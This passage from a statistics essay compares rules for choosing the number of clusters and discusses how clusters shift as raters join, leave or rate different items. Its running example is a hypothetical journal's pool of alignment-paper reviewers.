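The analyst chooses the smallest K whose gap is at least as large as the gap at K + 1 minus a margin for simulation error. Suppose that as K goes from 1 to 3, W falls from 100 to 50 to 45 in the real data and from 100 to 80 to 70 in the simulated data. The gaps are 0, 0.47 and 0.44, so the analyst chooses two clusters. If W had fallen the same way in the real data as in the simulated data, every gap would be zero and the analyst would choose one cluster.

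The estimated number of clusters depends on the reference data used to represent "no groups". The usual reference scatters points evenly over a box. In *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, Tibshirani and Walther (2005) simulated two long, narrow clusters and found three or more clusters in all 50 datasets with this reference. When they aligned the box with the main directions of the data, they found two every time. Neither box suits approve-or-reject ratings. Shuffled tables would suit them better, but comparing the ratings with shuffled tables would make a smooth range of opinion look like clusters.

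### Agreement between halves and resamples

Tibshirani and Walther's own rule, prediction strength, treats the choice of K as a prediction problem:

1. Split the raters into two random halves and divide each half into K clusters.
2. Assign the raters in the second half to the nearest cluster centres from the first half.
3. For each cluster in the second half, find the share of pairs that the first half's centres also put together.
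4. Take the lowest of these shares, and average it over many splits.

The analyst chooses the largest number of clusters, K, that scores at least 0.8 or 0.9. A single cluster always scores 1, so the analyst chooses K = 1 if no larger K reaches the threshold.

Halving a small pool leaves so few raters in each cluster that one misplaced rater sharply lowers the score. In the example pool, each half contains about six members of each school. If the first half's centres misplace one of those six, only 10 of the 15 pairs stay together, for a score of 0.67. The same mistake in a cluster of 12 would leave a score of 0.83, which passes the lower threshold. Even if no split had more than one misplaced rater, at least 40% of splits would need to have no misplaced raters for the average to reach 0.8. With strong schools, an analyst using all 24 raters would already misplace about two, so an analyst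 using prediction strength would very probably find only one cluster.

Fang and Wang, in *Selection of the number of clusters via the bootstrap method*, measure the instability of a clustering without halving the sample. The analyst draws two bootstrap samples, clusters each one, and assigns any missing raters to the nearest cluster. The instability is the share of rater pairs that share a cluster in one result but not in the other, and the analyst picks the number of clusters, K, that minimises it. The search has to start at two because a single cluster is always perfectly stable.

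Very large values of K are almost as stable, for equally trivial reasons. With 23 clusters, only one pair of the 24 raters shares a cluster, so two fits can disagree on at most 2 of the 276 pairs. Haslbeck and Wulff correct for this by dividing the instability by the value expected if raters were assigned at random to clusters of the same sizes. They tested values of K up to 50 on 150 points in three clear clusters. Two uncorrected methods chose 20 or more clusters in 32 and 57 of 100 runs, while the corrected versions chose three every time. With seven elongated clusters, the corrected versions chose seven in fewer than half of the runs and usually chose two or eight otherwise.

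Limiting the search to small K removes that problem, but according to von Luxburg, uncorrected instability rises with K even in data without clusters, which biases the choice toward smaller values.

### BIC on the example pool

BIC, the usual rule for latent class models, needs no resampling. It is

BIC = parameters × log(sample size) − 2 × log-likelihood

and the analyst picks the K with the lowest value. In the example pool, a second cluster adds 60 approval probabilities and one cluster share. For BIC to prefer two clusters, the log-likelihood must therefore rise by more than 61 × log(sample size) / 2. This is about 97 if the sample size is 24 raters, and about 180 if it is 360 ratings.

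Strong schools provide much less. On a contested item, a one-cluster model gives every verdict a probability of 0.5. A two-cluster model gives 0.8 to the 80% of verdicts that follow the rater's school and 0.2 to the rest. The average gain per rating is 0.8 × log(1.6) + 0.2 × log(0.4) = 0.19, which comes to about 35 over the pool's 180 contested ratings. Uncontested items add nothing. The same calculation for a full table, in which everyone judges every item, uses 720 contested ratings:

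| | Gain from the true schools | Gain needed, counting raters | Gain needed, counting ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example pool, strong schools | 35 | 97 | 180 |
| Example pool, weak schools | 8 | 97 | 180 |
| Full table, strong schools | 139 | 97 | 222 |
| Full table, weak schools | 33 | 97 | 222 |

The gains assume that the analyst knows each rater's school. Having to infer it lowers the first figure from 35 to about 20, but the model also fits noise, which raises the log-likelihood. By a rough calculation, fitting the approval probabilities with the raters in their true schools would raise the log-likelihood by about 55 in total. Searching for the best-fitting partition would bring the total closer to 97, still short of 180. BIC would therefore usually select one cluster in the example pool, although there are two.

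With a full table and strong schools, the answer depends on how the analyst defines the sample size. After both corrections the gain is roughly 150, so BIC selects two clusters if the sample size is the number of raters and one if it is the number of ratings. There is a good argument for counting raters, because the model treats raters, not ratings, as the independent cases. But two analysts could still apply BIC to the same complete table and disagree about whether the field has schools.

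### How the prior decides in a small pool

BIC approximates a Bayesian comparison of two models, and it works well only when each parameter is estimated from many observations. In the example pool, each approval probability is estimated from about three observations. The analyst can instead do the comparison directly by averaging over all possible approval probabilities.

With a uniform prior on those probabilities, the true partition in a typical strong pool makes the ratings several million times more probable than a single cluster does. But the analyst doesn't know the true partition, and there are about 8.4 million ways to divide 24 raters in two. If all of them are equally plausible beforehand, the number of partitions roughly cancels the true partition's advantage. Partitions that misplace only a rater or two also fit fairly well, so the evidence probably leans towards two clusters,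 though it could easily be hundreds of times stronger or weaker in a particular pool. With weak schools, the true partition makes the ratings only about a thousand times more probable, so the ratings barely change the odds between one cluster and two.

In such cases the prior on K matters a lot. If the ratings are three times as likely under two clusters as under one, an analyst who initially gave two clusters a 50% chance ends up at 75%, while one who gave them a 10% chance ends up at 25%.

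Evidence for a single cluster is also limited. *On the posterior distribution of the number of components* shows that the evidence for different numbers of clusters must satisfy a set of inequalities, whatever form the clusters take. In the example pool, if every division of the shares between two clusters is equally plausible, a two-cluster model puts all 24 raters in the same cluster with probability 2/25, or 8%. It is then identical to a one-cluster model, so the ratings are always at least 8% as probable under two clusters as under one. An analyst who starts with even odds between one and two clusters can therefore never become more than 93% sure that there is only one.

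### The Dirichlet process

Some analysts avoid choosing K by using a Dirichlet process, a prior that sets no limit on the number of clusters. It builds a partition one rater at a time. After n raters, the next one starts a new cluster with probability θ/(n + θ), and otherwise joins an existing cluster with a probability proportional to its size. The analyst has to choose θ, and for 24 raters this choice implies a great deal about K before anyone has rated anything:

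| θ | One cluster | Two clusters | Three or more | Average number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 49% | 36% | 15% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 4% | 16% | 80% | 3.8 |
| 3 | 0.04% | 0.4% | Over 99% | 7.1 |

Raising θ from 0.2 to 3 multiplies the odds of any two-cluster partition against a single cluster by 15, whatever the ratings are.

More raters would not solve the problem. In *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, Miller and Harrison (2013) proved that if the data come from a fixed number of groups, the probability a Pitman-Yor mixture assigns to the true number does not converge to 1. The result covers essentially all discrete data, which would include approvals and rejections. In *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, they showed that even when the data come from one bell curve of known width, the probability of a single cluster falls to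 zero as the sample grows.

The cause is that the prior gives substantial probability to tiny clusters. If 24 raters form two clusters, a Dirichlet process gives a probability of 28% to a split of 23 and 1, and only 2% to a split of 12 and 12. Separating one person from the rest lowers a partition's probability so little that partitions with a tiny extra cluster always keep some probability. Miller and Harrison saw this in simulated data from four groups, where typical partitions had four large clusters and a few very small ones. In a pool of reviewers, one person with unusual judgments could be mistaken for a separate school of thought.

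Biologists had been counting animal populations with software based on this prior. One dataset had 216 impalas from two subspecies, one of them rare, and Miller and Harrison warn that officials may rely on such studies. They see the result as a reason not to count groups with the Dirichlet process, rather than as a flaw in the process itself, which estimates the overall distribution of the data very well. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) extended the result to other priors.

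Miller and Harrison recommend putting a prior directly on K, for example one that halves the probability with each extra cluster. The posterior then converges to the true number, provided that the model describes each cluster correctly. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves that with even the slightest error in the assumed shape of the clusters, the probability of any particular number of clusters goes to zero as the data grow, because the model keeps adding clusters to compensate. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) calls such errors frequent in practice, and perhaps unavoidable.

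A latent class model of reviewers would certainly be misspecified, since it ignores that reviewers differ in strictness and talk to each other. These theorems concern unlimited data, so they cannot be used to predict what happens with 24 raters, but they show that recruiting more raters would not settle K unless the model also improved.

### How the rules perform in simulations

Tibshirani and Walther compared several rules on simulated data with known groups. One was the Calinski–Harabasz index, which compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them and cannot return one. Each row shows results for 50 datasets:

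| True groups | Gap statistic | Prediction strength | Calinski–Harabasz |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (200 points) | One in 49 | One in 50 | Two in 50 |
| Four overlapping groups of 25 | One in 50 | One in 35, four in 1 | Four in 13, eight or more in 21 |
| Three groups of 33, with 1,000 variables | One in 30, three in 8 | Three in 50 | Two in 50 |

The gap statistic and prediction strength rarely found groups that didn't exist, but they missed groups that overlapped. When either method returns one cluster, the pool may be undivided, or its groups may be too close together to detect. The Calinski–Harabasz index found overlapping groups more often, but it always returns at least two clusters, so it can't provide evidence that a pool is divided.

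In Akhanli and Hennig's simulations, no rule for choosing K was best throughout. With three compact groups in two dimensions, bootstrap instability was right in all 50 datasets and the silhouette in 44. With four groups in ten dimensions, the silhouette was right in 32 and bootstrap instability in only 9; it gave five groups in 23. A wrong K didn't always mean a much worse partition. On the same ten-dimensional data, one rule was right 45 times and another 36 times, but their average adjusted Rand indices were 0.934 and 0.930. A wrong K may therefore matter little to an editor who needs to know which raters belong together.

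In Haslbeck and Wulff's main tests, BIC found the right number of clusters in at least 99 of 100 runs for each kind of data. But each extra cluster in those two- or three-dimensional data needed only a few parameters, compared with 61 in the example pool.

These results are an uncertain guide to small expert pools. The smallest dataset in the three comparisons had 99 points, and no table had missing entries. Dalmaijer and colleagues simulated as few as ten people, but they used only the silhouette in that test, so they did not compare it with other rules. They also note that the designers of the gap statistic intended it for well-separated clusters, which experts in one small field may not form.

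### Whether a true number exists

All of these tests assume that there is a right answer, which is true in a simulation because the researcher created the groups. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, argues that for real data the answer depends on what the analyst wants from the clusters. He distinguishes realist aims, such as finding groups that exist whether or not anyone looks for them, from constructive aims, such as dividing the data in a useful way. For example, a company can usefully divide its customers into segments even if there are no gaps between the segments.

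Different aims can require different clusters from the same data. Hennig lists 13 properties that an analyst might want, including small distances within clusters, wide gaps between them, stability and a small number of clusters. Some of these conflict. If raters form a long, unbroken chain from relaxed to alarmed, an analyst who wants wide gaps between clusters would keep the chain whole, because it has no gaps. An analyst who wants small distances within clusters would split it, because raters at its two ends disagree strongly.

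Realists can reply that some data do have a true number of clusters. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) gives the example of electrical recordings from several neurons, where each signal comes from a particular cell. It adds that the form of each neuron's signals is usually far from clear, so a true number can exist and still be hard to estimate.

Statistical models alone are not enough to support the realist view. If the true groups are the components of a mixture, two of them may lie so close together that their combined distribution has a single peak. Hennig also notes that a small change to a mixture with K components can produce a distribution that a mixture with more components fits better. Telling the two distributions apart could take a very large dataset, even though they have different numbers of groups.

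Hennig still expects analysts to explain what they mean by a cluster and to test whether the data contain clusters of that kind, so he does not conclude that all divisions are equally good. He also thinks that if real groups exist, clusters that reflect them will serve many practical aims well.

For alignment reviewers, the dispute matters most when someone moves between practical and realist aims. An editor who assigns two reviewers to each paper can reasonably use two clusters, just as the robotics researchers in the earlier example let the deploying company choose K. The editor only needs to show that the division brings in more varied reviews than random assignment would. To say that the field has two schools of thought is a realist claim, and it needs evidence that there aren't one, three or four. In the example pool, the rules for choosing K can't provide that evidence even when the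 schools are strong. It might come instead from finding that two groups of reviewers trained in different places and cite different work.

### Reporting several values of K

Since data from a small pool rarely settle the number of clusters, K, an analyst can publish results for several values of K, including K = 1. Akhanli and Hennig recommend looking beyond the best-scoring solution, because others may score nearly as well. For chemical measurements of three types of wine, their preferred index ranked a seven-cluster solution first and the three-cluster solution second, although the three-cluster solution had an adjusted Rand index of 0.9 against the true types.

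Several values of K can also be right at once. If each of two schools contains a theoretical and an experimental wing, two clusters and four are both accurate descriptions at different levels of detail. *The elbow statistic* (Pérez-Reche, 2026) presents a method for testing each level separately. It uses

δ(K) = (fall in spread on reaching K clusters) / (fall in spread on adding one more) − 1

Suppose the spread within clusters is 100, 40, 35 and 32 for one to four clusters. Then δ is 60/5 − 1 = 11 for two clusters and 5/3 − 1 = 0.67 for three, because adding the second cluster reduced the spread far more than adding the third or fourth. The method repeats the calculation on many simulated datasets without groups and reports a p-value for each K, so several values of K can be significant, or none. Testing many values raises the risk of a false positive, and Pérez-Reche includes corrections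 for this. Like the gap statistic, the method uses evenly scattered reference data, which an analyst would have to replace for approve-or-reject ratings.

For an editor, the most useful output is probably a co-membership matrix for each K. Suppose that repeated fits of the example pool gave the following values:

| Pair | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| A and C | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
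| A and D | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Two raters at random, equal clusters | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

The editor could treat A and B as similar reviewers and A and C as different ones without deciding how many schools there are. Whether D belongs with A depends on K, so the editor should not rely on that pair. The last row matters because more clusters separate more raters by chance. When K = 4, finding two raters in different clusters is therefore weak evidence that they disagree, but finding them in the same cluster is stronger evidence that they are similar than it is when K = 2.

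Publishing solutions for several values of K also makes it harder for an analyst to pick the one that suits a favourite theory. If readers see only a two-cluster solution, they cannot tell whether the analyst tried three and four and disliked the results.

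## What happens when raters join or leave

The roster of active raters changes whenever a reviewer resigns or a journal recruits a new one. An editor who assigns one reviewer from each cluster needs "cluster 1" to mean the same group after the change as before. The bootstrap imitates losing about a third of the raters at random, but real rosters usually change by one or a few people at a time, and newcomers may hold views that nobody in the old pool held.

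### Viewpoints as more people arrive

The closest experiment comes from Q methodology. In *Factor Stability, Number of Significant Loadings, and Interpretation*, Fairweather (2001) reanalysed three studies in which locals and visitors sorted photographs of New Zealand. The 88 people in Coromandel sorted them by how natural the scenes looked, while the 111 in Westland and 66 in Rotorua sorted them by how much they liked the scenes. Fairweather repeated each analysis as people were added to the dataset, usually ten at a time, and correlated each viewpoint's ranking with its final ranking.

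One viewpoint dominated the Coromandel sample and was stable from the start. The analysis flagged eight of the first ten people for it, and their ranking correlated 0.99 with the final one, which rested on 51 people. Two viewpoints from the other studies took much longer to settle:

| People analysed | People flagged for "Pure Nature" (Westland) | Correlation with its final version | Correlation of "New Zealand Family" (Rotorua) with its final version |
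|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 50 (Westland) or 51 (Rotorua) | 12 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 60 | 22 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

When the Westland pool grew from 30 to 40, the number of people flagged for "Pure Nature" fell from ten to four. The first 30 had not changed their rankings, but adding ten people changed the factors, and most of those who had defined this one no longer met the flagging rules. The meaning of the viewpoint also shifted. In the earliest versions, photographs of buildings ranked last and a rubbish dump scored only −1, but in the final version the dump scored −4, the lowest possible score.

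Some of the instability in Rotorua came from changing the number of factors rather than adding people. Fairweather extracted eight factors at each stage but only five for the final version. Even with all 66 people in both analyses, the "New Zealand Family" factor correlated only 0.83 with its final version.

The experiment probably understates the problem in other ways. The later correlations compare mostly the same people, which pushes them towards 1. The Westland team had also interviewed people in batches, such as six farmers on one day and six business people on another. With people entered in that order, the early factors changed so much that Fairweather sometimes couldn't match them to the final ones, and so re-entered everyone in random order. A journal also adds raters in batches when it recruits several reviewers from one laboratory.

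Fairweather tentatively recommends six to eight flagged people per viewpoint for moderate stability and about 12 for high stability. Roughly 70% of participants in the three studies were flagged. At that rate, a pool of 24 raters with two equal viewpoints would have about eight flagged people for each, and reaching 12 for each would take about 34 raters. These figures assume a complete table.

Viewpoints with only one or two flagged people are the most fragile. Fairweather cites a 1996 mailing-list post in which Brown described adding two late arrivals to a five-factor study. The pattern changed among three factors. One of them kept all five of its flagged people, and the changes came where only one or two people defined a factor. Brown raised the possibility that automatic rotation was at fault, but Fairweather blames the small numbers, because each new person contributes so much to a factor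 that few others define.

### How one departure moves other raters

In k-means, a similar effect starts with the cluster's centre. If one rater leaves a cluster of n members, the centre moves by that rater's distance from it divided by n − 1. The divisor is 11 in a cluster of 12 but only 3 in a cluster of four. The boundary between two clusters lies halfway between their centres, so it moves too, and raters near it may change clusters. If they do, both centres move again.

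Suppose ten raters have these positions on a scale from relaxed to alarmed:

| A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 16 |

With K = 2, the best partition puts A, B, C and D in a relaxed cluster and the other six in an alarmed one. Then A leaves:

| Stage | Relaxed cluster | Its centre | Alarmed centre | Boundary |
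|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before A leaves | A, B, C, D | 5.25 | 13.67 | 9.46 |
| A leaves | B, C, D | 7.00 | 13.67 | 10.33 |
| E changes sides | B, C, D, E | 7.75 | 14.40 | 11.08 |
| F changes sides | B, C, D, E, F | 8.40 | 15.25 | 11.83 |

A's resignation moved two other raters to different clusters, although nobody changed their mind. Among the nine remaining raters, the adjusted Rand index between the old and new partitions is only 0.22. Trying more starting centres would not help, because each partition is already the best one for its set of raters. If the relaxed cluster had had 12 members and the same centre, A's departure would have moved the boundary only to 9.70, and E would have stayed in the same cluster.

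If A later returns, k-means started from the latest centres puts A back in the relaxed cluster but leaves E and F there too, because the boundary falls only to 11.13. A fresh run with many starts instead restores the original partition. The same ten raters can therefore end up in different clusters depending on the roster's history.

### When newcomers dissolve a cluster

Hennig worked out how many added points it takes to destroy an existing cluster. Hennig (2004), in *Breakdown points for maximum likelihood estimators of location-scale mixtures*, compares each original cluster with its best match after the addition, counting only the original points:

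similarity = 2 × (members that both clusters share) / (size of one + size of the other)

A cluster breaks down if this score is 2/3 or less, which is equivalent to the Jaccard threshold for a dissolved cluster. In *Dissolution point and isolation robustness*, Hennig (2008) applied the idea to many clustering methods, including k-means, and treated robustness as a property of each cluster as well as of the method.

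The 2004 examples use points on a line and mixtures of bell curves. In one, two clusters of 25 points have centres five standard deviations apart. If K is fixed at 2, adding one point about ten standard deviations beyond the farther centre is enough to merge them, because the new point forms a cluster alone. Similarly, if three newcomers arrive at 26, 27 and 28 in the ten-rater example, k-means with K = 2 puts them in one cluster and all ten existing raters in the other.

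Letting BIC choose K prevents this, since distant points can have their own cluster. Hennig calculated that it would take more than 650,000 distant points alone to merge the two clusters of 25, but just 13 points evenly spaced in the gap between the clusters led BIC to choose a single cluster.

For alignment reviewers, moderate newcomers are probably a greater threat to a partition than eccentric ones. Approve-or-reject ratings limit how far an eccentric newcomer can be from the others, since two raters can disagree on at most 60 items. But a journal could easily recruit several people whose views fall between two schools. Thirteen arrivals in a pool of 50 correspond to about six in a pool of 24, though the exact number would depend on the ratings. If the clusters then merged, the new result might be correct, because the gap that justified two clusters would have partly closed.

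Small clusters can break up even when BIC chooses K. Hennig placed a cluster of five points beside one of 45 and added six points inside the small cluster, two at each of three existing positions. BIC then chose five clusters, and the best match for the original five points contained only two of them, for a score of 4/7. The added points were exact copies, so they resemble the duplicates in a bootstrap sample more than they resemble six new reviewers.

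With K fixed, small clusters are also vulnerable because a few outlying points can count as a legitimate cluster and compete with real clusters of the same size, as Coretto and Hennig (2013) point out in *Consistency, breakdown robustness, and algorithms for robust improper maximum likelihood clustering*. *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017) cites similar findings for k-means, which resists points added to disrupt it when clusters are similar in size and well separated.

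A better algorithm can't fully solve the problem of raters joining or leaving. Hennig (2023), in *Some issues in robust clustering*, reports that no method with a fixed number of clusters is robust when that number is wrong, and argues that the data alone cannot distinguish a group of outliers from a small cluster. Someone therefore has to decide how many like-minded new raters count as a cluster, preferably before they join.

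### Leaving raters out on purpose

An analyst can find out in advance whose departure would matter with a leave-one-rater-out check, which removes each rater in turn, refits the clusters and records which other raters change cluster. The example pool needs only 24 refits. In the ten-rater case, removing A moves two people, removing F moves one (E), and removing any of the other eight moves nobody. The average adjusted Rand index is 0.88, but a high average can hide the effect of losing one influential rater, so the analyst should also report the worst case and name the rater whose removal causes it.

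This check shows how well the partition would hold up if one more rater left, but like any light subsampling, it changes the pool too little to establish that the clusters are real. Read in reverse, from the smaller pool to the full one, it also shows the effect of recruiting someone similar to an existing member, but it can't simulate a newcomer with an unfamiliar view.

Losing two raters can disrupt a cluster more than losing either one alone, especially if the cluster has only three members. A pool of 24 has 276 possible pairs and 2,024 possible trios, few enough to test them all. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of exhaustive check in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, using nine sets of expert annotations that marked brief disruptions in sleep recordings. They removed every possible combination of one to seven annotators,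 501 in all, and recalculated three measures of agreement each time.

As fewer annotators remained, the median agreement stayed close to its original low level (0.11 on one measure, where 0 means chance-level agreement), but the results varied more. Removing annotators 2 and 5 raised agreement markedly. Annotator 5 had marked 212 events on the two recordings used, compared with an average of 114. Kraft and colleagues still kept everyone, to avoid selecting the annotators who happened to agree.

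The study measured agreement among annotators but did not sort them into clusters. Its "clusters" are groups of marks close together in time. Average agreement does not show who agrees with whom, so it could stay steady while raters changed clusters. Testing cluster stability in a pool of reviewers would require repeating the exhaustive removals and comparing the reviewers' clusters at each step.

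### Keeping clusters recognisable

Even when a partition changes little, the analyst has to decide which old name to give each new cluster. One option is to choose anchor raters, who are likely to stay on the roster and whose cluster membership was stable in earlier checks. The new cluster that contains most of an old cluster's anchors then takes the old cluster's name.

Anchors can also help place newcomers. If two anchors from each school judged all 60 items, a newcomer with 15 ratings would share 15 items with each of them instead of 3.75. But the anchors' 240 reviews would cost $120,000 to $480,000 at the Alignment Journal's planned fees. Anchors also leave, and if each has a 20% chance of leaving in any year, a school with two anchors has a 24% chance of losing both within three years. If an anchor's opinions change, the school's name may come to refer to the anchor's new views.

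The analyst can avoid reshuffling by freezing the centres, which means keeping those from the first fit and assigning each newcomer to the nearest one. E and F would then have stayed in the alarmed cluster after A left. However, early mistakes become permanent, and a new school of raters cannot form its own cluster. Frozen centres would put the three newcomers at 26, 27 and 28 in the alarmed cluster, although they resemble each other far more than they resemble its members. A rule that flags raters unusually far from every centre would catch this case, because no original rater is more than 5.25 from the nearest centre and the newcomers are all more than 12 away.

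Such a rule can miss a new school when ratings are approve-or-reject. Suppose a third strong school joins the example pool. It shares the other schools' verdicts on uncontested items, sides with the first school on half of the contested items and sides with the second on the rest. Each of its members would look undecided between the two existing schools, and frozen centres would lead the rule to assign them to one or the other almost at random. However, the newcomers would agree with each other 68% of the time on average, compared with 59% with everyone else. To notice this evidence of a third school, the analyst has to compare the newcomers with one another as well as with the old centres.

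An analyst can compromise between freezing the clusters and refitting them freely by limiting how many raters may change clusters. Gadekar, Gionis and Marette (2025), in *Label-consistent clustering for evolving data*, study how to update clusters for new data while staying close to the previous solution. After A's departure, the total squared distance to the centres would be 35.3 if nobody could change clusters, 26.0 if one person could and 20.0 if two could. An editor might allow one change and accept a total of 26.0 to avoid reassigning both E and F. A low limit would also spread a real realignment over several refits.

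If the analyst refits freely, maximum-overlap matching can carry over the old names, with Hennig's threshold as a sensible minimum overlap. If a school of 12 splits into two groups of six, each group scores exactly 2/3 against the old school, so the old school has dissolved and both groups should get new names.

Matching clusters from year to year can still preserve a cluster's name for too long. Suppose two of a cluster's 12 members leave each year and two newcomers replace them. Each year's cluster clearly matches the previous one, but after six years it may contain none of the original members. Comparing every refit with the first year's clusters as well as the previous year's would reveal this turnover.

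### Delayed changes of K in Polis

The number of clusters can also switch back and forth as raters join or leave. Polis, an online tool that maps public opinion, has a rule to prevent this. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements written by other participants, and the software groups people while votes are still arriving. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* that the software places everyone who has cast at least seven votes on a two-dimensional map, runs k-means for each number of clusters K from 2 to 5, and finds the K with the highest silhouette. It adopts a new K only after that K has scored highest at least four times in a row.

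In *Opinion Groups*, the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, defends k-means as predictable and easy to interpret, though it acknowledges that the method can find only limited kinds of patterns. The rule for changing K fits this preference for predictability because it prevents a third group from appearing on the participants' map and vanishing within a few votes.

The displayed K can differ from what a fresh analysis would give. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, recomputed the number of groups and matched Polis's figure in 70 of the 112 conversations where both were available. The delay may not explain every mismatch, since Polis's figures also include votes cast after the study's time window. The study also says that each update starts from the previous map axes, the previous cluster centres and the running count towards a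 new K. This makes the groups steadier, but also lets them depend on the order of events, as when A left and returned.

A journal that copied the four-in-a-row rule would face much longer delays, because it might refit only once a quarter. Suppose a third school exists and K = 3 comes out best in 70% of refits, each independent of the last. The first run of four would take about 10.5 refits on average, or more than two and a half years. Until then, the official labels would show two schools, and editors would keep assigning reviewers as if the third did not exist.

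Requiring four refits in a row reduces false alarms. If refits were independent and K = 3 came out best by chance in 30% of them, the first run of four would take about 175 refits on average. But successive refits of a small pool share most of their raters and ratings, so a chance result can easily persist for four in a row. A better rule would count only refits that include a set number of new ratings. The journal should also publish each unsmoothed result beside the official labels, so that readers can see when K = 3 has come out best three times in a row but has not yet been adopted.

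## What happens when the rated items change

A cluster describes how raters divide over one set of items, and the same people may divide differently over another. The US Supreme Court is a well-documented example, with nine expert justices voting on the same cases. Lauderdale and Clark (2012), in *The Supreme Court's Many Median Justices*, ordered the justices from left to right by their votes in 175 non-unanimous cases between October 1967 and May 1969. Justice Black came furthest to the right in the 91 cases on criminal procedure and civil rights, but third from the left in the other 84. If each order were split into two clusters after the fifth justice, Black and Marshall would switch clusters, and the adjusted Rand index between the two partitions would be only 0.21.

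Over a longer period, a case's subject mattered more than its date. Across 4,186 cases from 1953 to 2006, a model that ignored both misclassified 3,148 votes. Giving more weight to cases on similar subjects cut the errors to 2,792, while giving more weight to cases from around the same date cut them only to 2,944.

Some topics unite raters who usually disagree. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) examined the fact-checking notes that users of X write and rate. Raters divided along two main lines, but both sides recognised fraudulent claims. Differences between declared groups also depend on the task. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) cite one study in which racial groups disagreed systematically about the sentiment of texts, and another in which neither race nor gender alone made much difference to ratings of chatbot safety. Alignment reviewers who divide over theoretical proposals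 might agree about experiments.

### Fewer contested papers in the example pool

Suppose next year's 60 papers include more experiments, and the two schools in the example pool disagree about only 10 of them instead of 30. Each rater still judges 15 papers and follows the school's verdict as often as before, but now sees an average of 2.5 contested papers instead of 7.5.

| | 30 contested papers | 10 contested papers |
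|---|---|---|
| Agreement within a strong school | 68% | 68% |
| Agreement between strong schools | 50% | 62% |
| Misplaced, strong schools, verdicts known | 3% | 16% |
| Misplaced, strong schools, verdicts estimated | 9% | About 30% |
| Misplaced, weak schools, verdicts known | 20% | 32% |
| Misplaced, weak schools, verdicts estimated | 37% | About 45% |

With estimated verdicts, the analyst would misplace about seven of the 24 raters if the schools are strong and 11 if they are weak, which is little better than a coin toss. The clusters have become harder to detect even though the raters' views have not changed.

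The schools still matter for the ten contested papers. If an editor stopped balancing reviewers across schools because the clusters had become less distinct, decisions on those papers would depend on which reviewers happened to be assigned.

### Four causes of an apparent shift

Even if the roster stays the same, this year's clusters could differ from last year's for four reasons:

- The mix of topics has changed, as in the example above.
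- The journal has changed its rating scale or instructions. If new guidelines tell reviewers to reject any paper without a complete proof, both schools may reject papers that only one of them used to reject.
- Raters have changed their views.
- Raters are inconsistent and would sometimes give a different verdict on the same paper if asked again.

The 25% inconsistency rate used earlier comes from *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025), in which 16 people labeled 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. People repeated their own label 74.2% of the time, while two different people agreed 66.7% of the time. Abercrombie and colleagues chose texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so ordinary texts would probably produce fewer changes.

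Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found similar inconsistency in moral choices. They asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six choices within and across sessions. People departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and more often when it involved more trade-offs. Someone who departs at random 20% of the time would give different answers on two occasions 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), so these rates are closer to the 25% than they look. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reported changes of 10% to 18% on controversial choices when people answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks.

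Counting ratings as consistent when they fall within one point of each other on a five-point scale can hide inconsistency. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), every repeated rating was within one point of the original, but two different raters also came that close in 78% to 84% of comparisons.

Measuring raters' self-consistency would also help explain disagreement within a school. A member of a strong school departs from its verdict on 20% of papers. If these departures are independent random errors, the rater would repeat their own verdicts 68% of the time when rating the same papers again, as often as two members of the school agree. If the departures are settled opinions, the rater would repeat every verdict.

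### What repeated papers can separate

A journal can distinguish the four causes by asking raters to judge some papers again:

1. Choose the papers at random. If the editor picks papers with surprising votes, the second votes will tend to be less extreme, which could look like a change of view.
2. Repeat them after a few weeks under the old instructions, to measure inconsistency.
3. Repeat them after a year. If the instructions have changed, give half of the raters the old version at random.
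4. Cluster the raters separately on the repeated papers and the new ones.

| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Repeated papers give the old clusters but new papers do not | Different topics |
| Raters with old and new instructions diverge on the same papers | Changed instructions |
| Verdicts change more over a year than over a few weeks, mostly in one direction | Changed views |
| Verdicts change equally often over both intervals, in both directions | Inconsistency |

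Repeat judgments would provide weak evidence. If all 24 raters judged five papers again, the journal would have 120 repeats at a cost of $60,000 to $240,000. A rise in changed verdicts from 25% to 35% would be only about 1.7 standard errors. The evidence about individual raters would be even weaker. At a 25% rate of inconsistency, about 10% of raters would change at least three of their five verdicts by chance, so two or three raters would seem to have switched sides.

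Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which people became less consistent as the time between ratings grew, one over minutes to days and the other over a week to a month. A retest after a few weeks may therefore understate how inconsistent experts would be after a year, especially if they remember their first ratings.

A control group helps when the journal wants to know whether an event changed people's views. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) compared people who took part in organised deliberation with a control group who did not. Across 71 policy questions, the spread of opinions fell by a median of 4.0% among participants and 6.8% in the control group. Without the control group, the researchers might have credited the deliberation with reducing the spread.

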